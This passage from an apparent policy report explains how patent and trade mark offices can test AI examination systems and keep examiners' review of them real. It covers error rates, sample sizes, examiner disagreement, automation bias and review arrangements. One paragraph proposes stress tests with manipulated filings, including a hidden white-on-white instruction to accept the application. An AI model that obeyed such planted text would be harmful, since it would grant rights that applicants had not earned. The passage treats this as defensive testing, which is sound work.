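| Applications the office should refuse | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all decisions | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Wrong refusals, as a share of all refusals | 16.7% | 3.2% |

The system makes nearly twice as many errors at office B. But a refused applicant has more reason to complain at office A, where one refusal in six is wrong.

Test results also depend on the system's data, its instructions and the staff who work with it. A system that searches only the national register will miss conflicts with unregistered marks, if the law protects those. The same model will refuse more good marks if it is instructed to refuse in doubtful cases. If clerks tidied up every list of goods before the test, the result applies only while they keep doing so.

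### Finding similar marks and judging confusion

The same model can suit one trade mark task and fail at another. In *When It Comes to Trademark Searches, AI Misses the Mark*, the trade mark lawyers Hopkins and Price (2026) offer the professional opinion, without measurements, that language models are valuable for drafting lists of goods and collecting evidence from websites but fundamentally limited in their ability to search the US register.

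Katyal and Kesari tested trademark search tools on 115 names that the US office had refused as confusingly similar to earlier marks. They ran the names through the office's public search system and four commercial tools. Recall ranged from 11% to 69%, with the office's system at 15%, and precision was below 7% for every tool. Markify, which makes one of the tools, funded the study, and its tool came second on recall. The searches date from 2019 and 2020, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's tools perform.

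A list in which one result in 16 is the mark that matters can help an examiner, who dismisses most of the others at a glance. A program that treated every result on such a list as a reason to refuse an application would be useless. This test could not have revealed that problem, because the office had refused all 115 names, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. An office that wants to delegate the decision also has to test the program on names it should accept.

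Comparing goods is another separate task. *Automatic similarity detection for trademark*, a 2026 journal article, presents models that predict whether EUIPO would treat two descriptions of goods or services as similar. The study used 107,570 EUIPO records from 2012 to 2024. Its best model scored above 90% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, where earlier approaches had not passed 70%. Such a model might compare parasols with awnings very well, but it does not take the names as input, so it would give the same answer for SOLFOLD as for a mark that nobody could mistake for SUNFOLD. INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* explains that examiners weigh all the factors together and draw on their own life experience as well as the evidence.

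Reichert reports a much higher score in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*. American trade mark law lists thirteen factors for judging confusion. Reichert had a language model extract the findings on each factor from about 4,000 decisions by the US office's trade mark board, which hears disputes between businesses. A simple rule then predicted the outcomes with 99.52% accuracy: there is confusion if the marks are similar and the goods are related, and not otherwise.

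This is good evidence that two factors dominate the board's reasoning. It is no evidence that a system could decide a new file, because the rule used the board's own findings. Most of the examiner's difficulty is in deciding whether SOLFOLD and SUNFOLD are similar enough. The board may also have worded some findings to fit a conclusion it had already reached, which would make the outcome even easier to predict from them.

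Absolute grounds need different tests. Xu and Ashley (2025), in *Label-Free Distinctiveness*, used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to rank 95 marks by distinctiveness, from generic to invented. The ranking had a correlation of about 0.72 with experts' labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The marks came from textbook-style exercises, which are probably clearer than the applications an office receives.

### Reaching the right patent decision for the wrong reason

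The most realistic patent test so far is *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 AI models 1,000 US patent applications as originally filed. Each model had up to 50 steps to search more than a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, read what it found and write the first office action, the letter in which an examiner accepts or rejects the claims. An earlier test the paper describes offered models only eight candidate documents. Wang and colleagues compared the results with what the real examiners had done. They also trained a small model, PatEx-Agent, on examples of patent searches.

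| Model | Same decision as the examiner | Examiner's documents found | Examiner's documents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 87.6% | 35.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 83.7% | 30.4% | 16.8% |
| PatEx-Agent, 4 billion parameters | 82.9% | 38.7% | 18.2% |

The model that agreed most often with the examiners used less than a fifth of the documents they had relied on. It may have found other documents that were just as good, which the scoring doesn't count. But a program can also match many of the examiners' decisions without assessing the applications. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) notes that US examiners often reject applications at first. If examiners had rejected, say, 85% of the test applications, a program that rejected everything would have scored 85%. An office should always compare a system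 with a crude program like this.

The reasons matter because the applicant has to answer them. If the system rejects the parasol claim over an irrelevant umbrella patent and misses the tripod catalogue, the company can easily defeat the objection and get a patent it should not have. Claude Opus 5 had the best score for naming the right legal grounds, such as lack of novelty or obviousness, at only 56.9 out of 100.

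Model size was a poor guide to performance on a particular task. PatEx-Agent found more of the examiners' documents than a general model about a hundred times larger. PatEmbed-Large, which only retrieves patents, found 46.0% of the examiners' patents in its first 100 results, about the same as Claude Opus 5 with the same limit. It would make a reasonable search aid, but it cannot make decisions. More capable general models are already available, and an office would have to test those on its own files too.

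Other tests isolate a single step. In *Is It Novel and Why?*, Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) gave models a patent claim and the closest earlier patent, and had them identify which of the claim's features the earlier patent disclosed, and where. The 3,658 claims came from EPO files. Half were claims as filed, which the examiner had found not to be new, and half were the versions the EPO eventually granted.

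Applicants usually get past a novelty objection by adding features, so granted claims tend to be longer. A program could guess which claims were granted by counting words. Knappich and colleagues balanced claim lengths in their data, but classifiers trained on it still relied on other shortcuts. The researchers then built a set of 278 claims on which the shortcuts failed. Language models without special training did about as well on those claims as on the rest.

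That is encouraging for checking novelty against a document somebody has already found. However, all the claims came from computing and related fields, and from applications the EPO eventually granted. The dataset also leaves out rejections for lack of inventive step, so an office cannot use it to test whether a model can judge if combining the hinge with the lock was obvious.

A fluent draft is weak evidence that a decision is sound. *PatRe* (2026) tested models on writing office actions and applicants' replies, and concludes that they imitate the language of examination very well but struggle to analyze prior art precisely. Chikkamath (2026) argues in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* that reported gains in patent search often come from how researchers built the test rather than from better searching.

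### Writing down the task

An office should therefore describe the task before it collects any cases. For trade marks, the task might be to decide whether to accept a word mark in Latin letters, for goods in classes 18 and 20, by comparing it with earlier registered word marks, when nobody has filed evidence or argument. That would exclude logos and cases where an applicant claims that the public already knows the name. The description should also specify the version of the model, its instructions, the register it searches, the confidence threshold and what staff do to the file beforehand.

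These limits protect applicants only if the system detects files that fall outside them. The office should include some of these files in the test and count it as an error if the system decides one instead of referring it.

If the system is going to issue refusals by itself, the office should also count a refusal made for the wrong reason as an error. Suppose the system refuses SOLFOLD and cites an irrelevant mark, when SUNFOLD would have justified the refusal. The outcome is right, but the company receives a letter that makes no sense. *PEDANTIC* (2025) shows how to check for such errors. It tests whether models can tell that a patent claim is unclear by comparing their reasons with those the examiner wrote in the original rejection.

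### What past decisions can't show

The office then needs reference decisions, which are cases with answers it can score the system against. It has a huge number of past decisions, but many have never been challenged.

Refusals are especially hard to check. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* explains that no rejection of a US application is absolute, because the applicant can respond and reopen the case even after a "final" rejection. The dataset therefore labels an application as rejected if the examiner rejected it and the applicant then abandoned it. An applicant may give up because the examiner was right, or because they ran out of money or lost interest in the product, and the file looks the same in each case.

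Zheng (2025), in *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, instead looks at what happened to patents after grant. Zheng trained an algorithm on US applications to predict how often later patents would cite each one. The study relied on the roughly random assignment of applications to examiners within a technical unit, which should give lenient and strict examiners applications of similar quality.

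In Zheng's hypothetical example, lenient examiners grant 700 of 1,000 applications and strict examiners grant 500 of another 1,000. The algorithm removes the 200 lenient grants with the lowest predicted citations, which leaves 500 patents in each group. In the real data, the patents left in the lenient group had up to 26% more citations than those the strict examiners granted. A second algorithm, trained on examiners' past decisions instead of citations, produced a gain of about 17%.

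No examiner worked with either algorithm, since Zheng applied them to decisions examiners had already made. The comparison also only turned grants into refusals. It couldn't show whether the algorithm would be right to grant an application that an examiner had refused, because refused applications have no later record of quality.

Citations are a weak measure of whether a patent was correctly granted. To be patentable, the parasol must have been new and not obvious on the filing date. A small improvement can pass that test and never be cited, while a patent that the office should have refused may be cited often because it covers something the whole industry uses. Zheng accepts that the first algorithm assumes examiners are trying to grant highly cited patents. The second is trained without that assumption, but the 17% gain is still measured in citations. The study is better evidence that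 examination could improve than that either algorithm applies patent law correctly.

Trade mark decisions have a similar gap. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that distinctiveness depends on whether a mark can set goods apart in consumers' minds. An examiner's decision is only an estimate of that. An office could commission consumer surveys for a few test cases, although Xu and Ashley consider surveys costly and subjective.

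### Building better reference decisions

An office should test the system on cases drawn at random from recent applications within the task description, including badly scanned and badly written ones. Files chosen for convenience are rarely representative. Knappich and colleagues started with 364,000 applications and kept 4,400 after dropping those that were never granted or lacked suitable documents. That is reasonable for research, but an office that tested only its tidiest files would underestimate the system's errors.

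The test must also keep the answers from reaching the system. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), a collection of 18,000 US patent appeals, splits the opinions in about 15,000 of them so that the text given to a model does not reveal the result. A model may also have been trained on the answer, since patent files are mostly public. Katyal and Kesari could not tell whether the search tools had been trained on the names in their test. New patent applications largely avoid this problem because the office has not yet published them. The system would have to run where its supplier cannot see the applications.

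Several examiners should then decide each case independently, with enough time to do it properly. They should not see the system's answer, the original decision or one another's views. An examiner who knows that the system refused SOLFOLD may look for reasons to agree.

The office can add invented cases to cover rare situations, but somebody has to check those answers too. Xu and Ashley had GPT-4o make up five products for each name, one for every level of distinctiveness. In their example, the name Salt for energy drinks counts as "fanciful", the top level. But they define fanciful marks as invented words, and salt is an ordinary word, so a system that gave the correct legal answer would be marked wrong.

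### How much examiners disagree

Grant rates give a first indication of how much the outcome depends on who examines an application. In Zheng's hypothetical example, two groups of examiners receive similar applications, and one grants 70% while the other grants 50%. The choice of group therefore changes the outcome for at least 20 applications in every 100. The true figure could be higher, because the strict group may grant some applications that the lenient group would refuse.

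Zheng also compared examiners with one another, treating any disagreement with the algorithms' choices as an "error" by the examiner. Busy examiners made more "wrong" refusals and more "wrong" acceptances. Experienced examiners made fewer "wrong" refusals but more "wrong" acceptances. These results show that workload and experience affect decisions, but not whether the examiner or the algorithm was right.

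Comparing past cases can mislead because the evidence may differ between them. *A likelihood of confusion similar facts different trademark decisions*, by the intellectual property firm Dennemeyer, describes two EUIPO appeals between virtually the same parties that had nearly opposite outcomes. It attributes this to slight differences in the evidence, so the decisions may both have been right. To rule out such differences, an office has to give examiners the same file.

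An office can measure how often examiners agree by having them decide the same files blind, but some of that agreement will be due to chance. Suppose two examiners each refuse 20% of applications and agree on 84% of them (invented figures). If each had refused applications at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 68%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their actual agreement is halfway between 68% and 100%, which statisticians call a kappa of 0.5.

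The test should include files on which examiners split, even though they have no clear answer, because the system will receive such files after launch. The office should score these files separately. It can also check whether the system refers more cases as the examiners' disagreement grows. If ten examiners split six to four on SOLFOLD and the system reports high confidence, it has probably missed something.

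### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the system decides *n* randomly chosen cases and gets them all right. If its true error rate were *q*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% assurance that the error rate is below *q*, the office needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

This is roughly 3 divided by *q* when *q* is small. The table also shows how many cases the office needs if it allows the system one or two errors.

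| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 950 | about 1,260 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 23,700 | about 31,500 |

The three rates correspond to the thresholds calculated earlier for extensions, trade marks and revocations, assuming that examiners never err. "95% assurance" means that a system at or above the stated error rate would pass at most one time in twenty.

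A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.25%, half the limit in the middle row, it has only a 22% chance of completing 598 cases without an error. The office may prefer a larger test that allows a few errors, but it has to choose the number beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Only cases the system would decide by itself count towards the total. If it refers 30% of files to a human, the office needs about 855 files to get 598 decisions. Near-copies don't count separately either, because twenty almost identical applications from one company are closer to one test than to twenty.

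The office also needs enough test cases for each type of error. To rule out a 0.5% rate of wrongful acceptance, it needs 598 applications that it should refuse. If such applications make up a tenth of the total, the office would have to draw nearly 6,000 applications at random or deliberately include a higher share of them in the sample.

For patents, the examiner time required soon becomes prohibitive. Zheng cites an estimate that US examiners spend about 19 hours on an application. At that rate, having three examiners decide each of 598 files would take about 34,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's work at 1,700 hours a year. Testing 15,000 files the same way would take about 500 years of work.

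No office will establish a 0.02% error rate for patents this way, but it may not have to. If examiners err in 5% of cases, the earlier threshold for a revocation was about 0.95, so the system would have to decide 59 test cases without an error. If a second examiner checks the first, the number rises to 117. Since the threshold applies to every case the system decides, the office should draw the test cases from those in which the system is least confident but would still be allowed to decide. The office also has to measure the examiners' error rate in the blind test rather than assume it is 5%.

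### When the reference decisions are wrong

The sample sizes are valid only if the reference decisions are right. If 50 of the 1,000 reference decisions in a test are wrong, a perfect system would disagree with those 50 and appear to have a 5% error rate. A system that had learned the examiners' bad habits might repeat all 50 mistakes and appear perfect. Adding more cases would not let such a test confirm an error rate of 0.5%.

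Experts can start by re-examining the cases in which the system and the reference decision disagree. This would show that a perfect system was right in those cases, but it would miss the errors of a system that copies mistakes in the reference decisions, because those errors are all in cases where the two agree. The experts therefore have to re-examine the cases of agreement too. To rule out a 0.5% error rate, they would need to look at about 600 cases, so in a test of that size they may as well re-examine every case.

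Taking a majority vote among examiners reduces errors. If three examiners each err in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, which is still above the limit. With five examiners the figure drops to about 0.1%. In practice their mistakes are related, because they have had the same training and are prone to the same hindsight bias, so the true error rates will be higher. Re-examination should therefore add something new, such as a longer search, a specialist in the technology or written argument for each side. The experts should not know which answer came from the system.

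### Small groups and manipulated filings

A system can pass the overall test and still treat one group of applications badly, such as the marks containing a Spanish word in the earlier example. If that group makes up 2% of applications, a random test of 598 will include about 12 of its members. Even if the system gets all 12 right, the office can only rule out error rates above about 22% for that group. Before testing, the office should choose the groups it is worried about and collect extra cases for each. Likely groups include applications in particular technologies and the translated and self-written applications already mentioned.

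Past filings also come from people writing for human readers. Katyal and Kesari expect applicants to adapt to search tools that have learned from the office's decisions, the office to adjust its methods in response, and applicants to adapt again. They compare this to how a sticker on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car. A system that did well on last year's applications may do worse once attorneys have studied it.

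To prepare for this, the office can take cases with known answers and alter them as a clever applicant might. It could add ten trivial features to a claim, which might have fooled the classifiers that treated length as a sign of novelty. It could also call the hinge a "lateral articulation member" in the description so that a search misses ordinary hinges, or insert an instruction to accept the application in white text on a white background. None of these changes should affect the decision. The office should also make changes that ought to affect it, such as removing the spring lock from the claim, to check that the system isn't ignoring the details.

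The sample-size table doesn't help with testing whether applicants can trick the system, because an applicant who finds a trick that works can use it in every filing. One successful trick in testing is enough reason for the office to hold back the system until someone fixes the weakness.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested, so the office should test again whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions, the threshold or the database it searches. A change in the law can also make the reference decisions outdated. If a court ruled that examiners must give more weight to the Spanish meaning of SOLFOLD, examiners would have to decide the affected test cases again before the office could score the system on them.

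To approve a system, the office needs to test it on cases the developers have never seen. Rerunning the old cases quickly shows what a change has broken, but it is a poor basis for approval because the developers will have used those cases to correct the system.

The office should also count every attempt at the test. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the 598-case test by luck. If a supplier submits 20 such versions, each tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An office that sees only the successful result would think it had 95% assurance. It should therefore require the supplier to disclose every failed attempt, and it should make the next test larger.

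## Deciding what people must still do

After a system passes its tests, an office must still decide whether examiners will review every case, only the uncertain ones, or a sample. Many offices have promised that a person will make every final decision. This promise helps an applicant only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree with the system. An office with a backlog can easily leave examiners too little time to do this.

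### What offices let AI do in 2025 and 2026

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has moved more cautiously on patents, where AI is mainly a search aid, than on trade marks. According to Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025), examiners used one AI tool almost 850,000 times in the year to February 2025. Mondaq describes a pilot from October 2025 in which applicants can get an AI-generated search report before an examiner starts work.

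*Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (Snell & Wilmer, 2026), a law firm's account of an April 2026 USPTO webinar, reports that patent examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination. The office had given such a tool to supervisors for feedback. It planned small trials in which AI would summarise inventions and match each part of a claim to passages in earlier documents. USPTO slides also describe AI that would write a complete office action from an examiner's notes, which is the draft-decision level of the scale. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Acting Commissioner for Patents Barry Schindler said review could be shortened to one year by giving examiners AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

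The USPTO's *Head of the class* describes a trade mark tool called Class ACT, which assigns goods and services to international classes and adds codes for the images in a logo. It had analysed 250,000 applications by the summer of 2026. Since 1 July, all trade mark staff, including the attorneys who examine applications, have also had a language model for summarising, research and drafting. The office's slogan for this is "Examining attorneys lead, tools support."

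The EPO uses AI for initial prior art searches, translation and classification. Its policy is that people make the final decisions and staff verify AI output independently wherever possible. *UK IPO sees growing role for AI in patents process* (Clarke-Williams, 2025) reports that the UK office's deputy head expects AI to do more of the work of assessing patents, with human oversight remaining a key part. Under that description, AI's role could range from helping with searches to producing a finished draft.

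IP Australia has the broadest legal power of these offices but describes a modest use of AI. Its tools aid searches and make recommendations. They sort patent applications, predict which ones are ready for examination, find nearly identical trade marks and suggest classes. It has also tested AI for drafting trade mark examiners' reports. It mentions automated decision-making but doesn't name the decisions.

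EUIPO and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean offices have all used AI to look for similar logos, which is again a search aid. Preiss describes offices across Europe and Asia adding tools that flag filing errors and predict outcomes. A predicted outcome is in effect a recommendation, but Preiss's description is too general to show how far each of these four offices has gone.

### Steps that already run without an examiner

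None of these accounts describes an AI system objecting to, accepting or refusing an application by itself. The EPO's automatic notices about unpaid fees involve no judgement, but classification comes closer to delegating a judgement to the system.

The EPO Staff Committee's *AI and Quality* describes the "AI-autoclose" procedure. Many documents reach the EPO with classes that another patent office or an outside classifier has chosen. Since June 2024, in fields where the EPO considers its AI model proficient, software has compared those classes with the model's suggestions. If they match and other conditions are met, the software closes the file without review by any of the EPO's authorised classifiers. In mid-2025, 46% of classification tasks needed no human classification at the EPO, and the office's target is 90%.

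Relying on a match between the outside classifier and the model is sensible if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. They would sometimes choose different wrong classes, so at most about 1.2% of matches would be wrong. But if the model learned from the same outside classifiers' past work, it may repeat their mistakes, and a match would be much weaker evidence.

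Classifying a document does not decide anyone's rights, but a search can miss a document placed in the wrong class. In early 2025 the committee polled staff who work with the classification. Of the 247 who replied, 167 were dissatisfied with the quality of AI-autoclose, 33 were satisfied and 47 did not know the procedure existed. The poll is weak evidence about quality, because respondents chose whether to reply and the committee opposes the policy, but it is better evidence that some staff were relying on an automated step without knowing about it.

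Management's answer is known only from the committee's slides. A vice-president reportedly told a budget meeting that staff still did the work by hand in areas where AI fell short of the required quality, but "where AI is right, it is always right". The quoted claim is a tautology, but it may mean that the EPO automates only the fields in which the model has proved reliable. That would be a good policy, and the office could support it by publishing error rates for each field.

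Class ACT also runs before any attorney has seen the file. A USPTO official quoted by Snell & Wilmer said it had turned "5 months into 5 seconds", and new applications became searchable almost at once. The step is fairly harmless because an attorney who examines the mark later can notice a wrong class.

### The argument for keeping AI advisory

*Toward a Non-Dispositive, Human-First Agenda for Public Sector AI* (Ma, 2022) is the most detailed argument by an office insider against delegating decisions to AI. Ma was the USPTO's director of emerging technology but wrote in a personal capacity. Ma argues that AI should be "non-dispositive", meaning that a public body should not let it decide cases by itself. Under Ma's principles, the body should use AI to supply information that its experts lack and to reveal their blind spots. AI may also do clerical work, provided an expert can review it and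 step in.

Ma considered a program trained on past files to separate applications that examiners had allowed from those they had rejected. His main example was the American test for whether an invention is the kind of thing a patent can cover. An examiner first asks whether the claim concerns an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon, and if so, whether the claim adds "significantly more". Ma thought a program might predict the result with 90% accuracy without applying the test, by using words and flowcharts that tend to appear in rejected applications.

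He drew three objections from this. First, such a program would not be applying patent law. Second, patent attorneys would soon learn which phrases made approval more likely and use them in applications. Third, because the program could not explain a rejection, applicants would not know how to fix their claims, even though much of examination consists of an examiner and an applicant working towards a claim the office can allow.

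The last objection is much weaker than it was in 2022. A language model can now go through the legal test step by step and suggest an amendment, and the USPTO plans to have AI outline the analysis that Ma called a "fantastical" task for a machine. But the applicant needs a correct explanation, and even the best model that Wang and colleagues tested was weak at naming the legal grounds. The first objection has also weakened, because an office can now check whether a system's reasons follow the law. The risk of manipulation is still just as serious, because an attorney can try out wording on a similar model before filing.

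Another reason for caution is that judgement is hard to test. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, distinguish tasks with a clear correct answer, such as sorting requests for legal advice by area of law, from tasks on which reasonable lawyers disagree. They argue that using AI for the second group would change the legal profession most, but that claims about its performance there are also the most prone to exaggeration because they are hard to disprove. Their examples involve GPT-4 and are now dated, but reasonable examiners still disagree about obviousness. They recommend studying professionals as they use AI in their daily work. An office that intends to keep a person in charge would therefore need to test the examiner and the system together.

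The EPO's policy assumes that people and AI together do better than either alone. They can do better, as in the radiology work Jia and colleagues described. But this requires the examiner to correct more of the system's mistakes than she introduces herself, and an office can't assume that she will.

### What a backlog justifies

The usual argument for delegation is that offices cannot keep up. In the United States, 522,149 patent applications were waiting for a first examination in 2018, according to Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025). The latest figures come from *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The backlog peaked at about 838,000 in January 2025 and had fallen to about 756,000 by August 2026. The USPTO wants to bring it below 599,000.

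At that pace, the office would reach its goal in about three more years. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to get there before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025 and has stayed there. Squires (2026), the USPTO's director, told Congress that the backlog would fall to an interim target of about 688,000 by the end of September 2026, but in August it was still about 68,000 above that.

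Delay is expensive for applicants. The USPTO says its own studies found that cutting the wait by one week raises an American company's value by about $35,000 on average. Competitors also have to wait to learn what they may copy.

A backlog is a good reason to use AI, but not in itself a reason to let AI decide. If AI hypothetically cut the average examination from the 19 hours that Zheng cites to 12, the same examiners could handle nearly 60% more applications and still decide each one. Schindler's hope of a one-year review also keeps examiners involved. He expects those who use AI agents to have time to "pick up the phone and have conversations" with applicants.

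The backlog figure can also mislead, because it counts only applications waiting for an initial decision. While the backlog was falling, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. One possible reason is that the USPTO rewards examiners more for a first office action than for later ones. An office that delegated first actions to AI could shrink its backlog quickly but leave applicants waiting just as long for a patent, because examiners would still have to deal with all the replies.

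Delegation could make decisions more consistent, since applicants would no longer depend on whether they drew a lenient or a strict examiner. It could also make them more accurate. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reports that in the USPTO's own quality checks for fiscal year 2023, between 92% and 98% of the patents examiners approved met each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% met all four.

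This is a serious argument against assuming that a human decision is the safe option. It would justify delegating patent grants if a system did better than 84% on the same check. The test by Wang and colleagues does not show that a system can do so, because it measured agreement with examiners' first decisions. The USPTO's figure also covers only granted patents, so it does not measure how often examiners wrongly refuse applications.

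### Why sign-off can be empty

The people who would review AI decisions already have little time. According to GAO's 2025 report, the USPTO allots each examiner a number of hours per application, depending on the examiner's seniority and the technology. One examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 hours for satellite communications. A junior examiner might get 30.2 hours for the fishing lure, more than twice what the most senior examiners get.

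Examiners meet their targets by earning "counts". A first office action earns 1.25 counts, and later ones up to 0.5. If the office gave examiners AI drafts and kept this system, an examiner who approved a draft in ten minutes would earn as much as one who spent a day finding it was wrong. The second examiner would also fall behind on her other files.

Examiners in GAO's focus groups, nearly 50 in all, reported putting output ahead of quality. According to Patent Progress' *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025), some also pointed out that they can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. The USPTO has since required examiners to review more applications, given them less training and expanded AI search, all to reduce the backlog, according to GAO's 2026 report. The EPO's staff committee likewise argues that managers there judge staff largely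 on speed, so staff have a strong incentive to reuse AI results without a critical look.

Examiners may also trust the system too much, even when they have enough time. Accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

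Patent examiners work more slowly than radiologists and can look things up, so they might be better at resisting bad advice. But the gap between experienced and inexperienced radiologists is worrying for an office that is losing experienced staff and cutting training, because more of its reviewers would be inexperienced and so more likely to accept a mistake.

Officials do not always favour computers over people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, also in 2023, published three experiments from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When advice conflicted with other evidence, participants were no more likely to follow it from an algorithm than from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, since a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had recently shaken the Dutch government. The result is only partly reassuring, because people can also defer too readily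 to a human expert.

### Checking that review is real

Five checks can help an office find out whether its examiners are really deciding.

The office can compare how long an examiner spends on a file with how long it takes to read the claims and the main documents. An examiner who approves a patent rejection in four minutes has almost certainly not read them. Averages can hide such fast approvals, so the office should look at the fastest ones separately.

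**Evidence.** An examiner who sees only the system's summary can't judge whether it is true. According to Snell & Wilmer, one of the USPTO's conditions for its planned tools is that examiners can trace every suggestion to a source. That lets an examiner check the umbrella patent that the system cites, but it won't help her notice a tripod catalogue that the system missed. To find that, she needs to be able to run her own search, and the office has to give her time for it. She also needs to know which earlier steps were automatic. In the poll, 47 of the EPO staff did not know this.

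**Authority.** An examiner should be able to reject the system's answer without asking a supervisor or losing credit towards her target. If she must justify disagreeing in writing but can agree with one click, the office is encouraging her to agree. It could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases.

**Changed decisions.** The office should record how often examiners change the system's decisions. If tests show that the system is wrong in 5% of cases and examiners change only 0.2% of its decisions, they are missing nearly all of its errors. But a rate close to 5% doesn't prove that examiners are finding the errors, because they may be changing correct decisions. In the invented example below, each examiner reviews 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong.

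| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 50 | 50 |
| System's errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 90 |

Both reviewers change 5% of the decisions. Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, while reviewer B nearly doubles their number.

**Planted errors.** To tell the two reviewers apart, the office can slip files with known mistakes into the ordinary workload. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. A patent office could use mistakes the system made in testing, including missed documents and false statements. It should plant both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, since a reviewer may be alert to only one kind. It must also keep the planted decisions from reaching applicants.

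If examiners catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the office can estimate that they catch 75% of such errors, with a plausible range of about 63% to 84%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or so frequent that examiners become unusually careful. The office should use the results to judge the arrangement as a whole, because examiners who are punished for missing planted errors might start overturning good decisions to be safe.

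The USPTO intends to expand its patent tools only if trials show clear gains in quality. Snell & Wilmer's list of measures includes time saved, the clarity of first office actions, changes in later rounds of examination and examiner satisfaction. An examiner who approved everything could do well on several of these, so the trials would be more informative if they included planted errors.

An office can also have the examiner record a provisional view before she sees the system's answer, which makes it harder for the answer to sway her. This saves less time, since she has to do most of the work herself, but it may be worthwhile for a patent grant or a contested opposition.

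### Reviewing every case, the uncertain ones or a sample

Examiners' time is limited, so reviewing every decision may not be the safest approach. Suppose an office has 100 hours to spend on 1,000 trade mark decisions, 50 of which are wrong. The table compares three ways to spend those hours. The figures are invented and don't account for examiners wrongly changing correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Files reviewed | Time per file | Errors in those files | Errors caught | Errors left |
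|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Refer the least certain fifth | 200 | 30 minutes | 35 | 28 | 22 |
| Check a random sample afterwards | 50 | 2 hours | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | About 48 |

Referral works best here because examiners spend their time where most of the errors are. That depends on the system referring the files it is most likely to get wrong. If it were overconfident and only 10 of the 50 errors were in the referred files, examiners would catch perhaps 8 and leave 42, and a hurried look at every file would be better.

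Checking a random sample corrects very few errors, but it covers decisions the AI system was confident about, which are not referred to a person. An office that refers uncertain cases should therefore also sample the rest. Finding no errors in 50 files would rule out only error rates above about 6%, so the office may need to combine several months' samples.

The USPTO already uses two of these arrangements for people. A senior examiner has to approve everything a junior examiner issues. Examiners who complete a programme can sign their own work, and supervisors then review a sample of it. An AI draft that an examiner signs is roughly like a junior colleague's work, except that an AI system can produce far more of it.

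In its 2025 report, GAO found that supervisors reviewing examiners' work did not have to choose files at random and could leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. An examiner could pass even if every reviewed file contained an error. An office that sampled AI decisions this way could easily conclude that a poor system was working well, so offices should choose files at random and count every error.

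Which arrangement suits a decision depends mostly on its gravity and on how easily the office can undo it:

- **Full review** suits granting, refusing or revoking a patent, refusing an extension when that would end a right, and deciding a contested opposition. The examiner needs enough time to reach her own view, so the office may save rather little.
- **Referral** suits granting unopposed extensions and accepting trade marks when the search finds nothing close. The system should be able to accept or refer, but not refuse.
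- **Sampling alone** suits assigning classes, issuing certificates and other steps that the office can correct before anyone loses much.

Refusing a trade mark falls between the first two. The applicant can appeal or file again, but a small business may give up on receiving an official refusal. It therefore seems better to have an examiner decide each one, rather than rely on referral, until the office knows how often applicants challenge wrongful refusals.

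Referral also changes the examiners' work, because they see mostly difficult cases. This could make them better at such cases, but new staff would have fewer easy files to learn from. The EPO's staff committee thinks a person who classifies files needs to review at least 700 a year to stay competent, and that if people classified only 10% of files afresh, there might be too little new material to train the model. These are the committee's own estimates for classification, and the numbers for examination may be quite different. An office could guard against both problems by giving examiners some ordinary files to decide without AI, which would also provide up-to-date figures for how often its examiners are wrong.

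## Giving reasons and correcting mistakes

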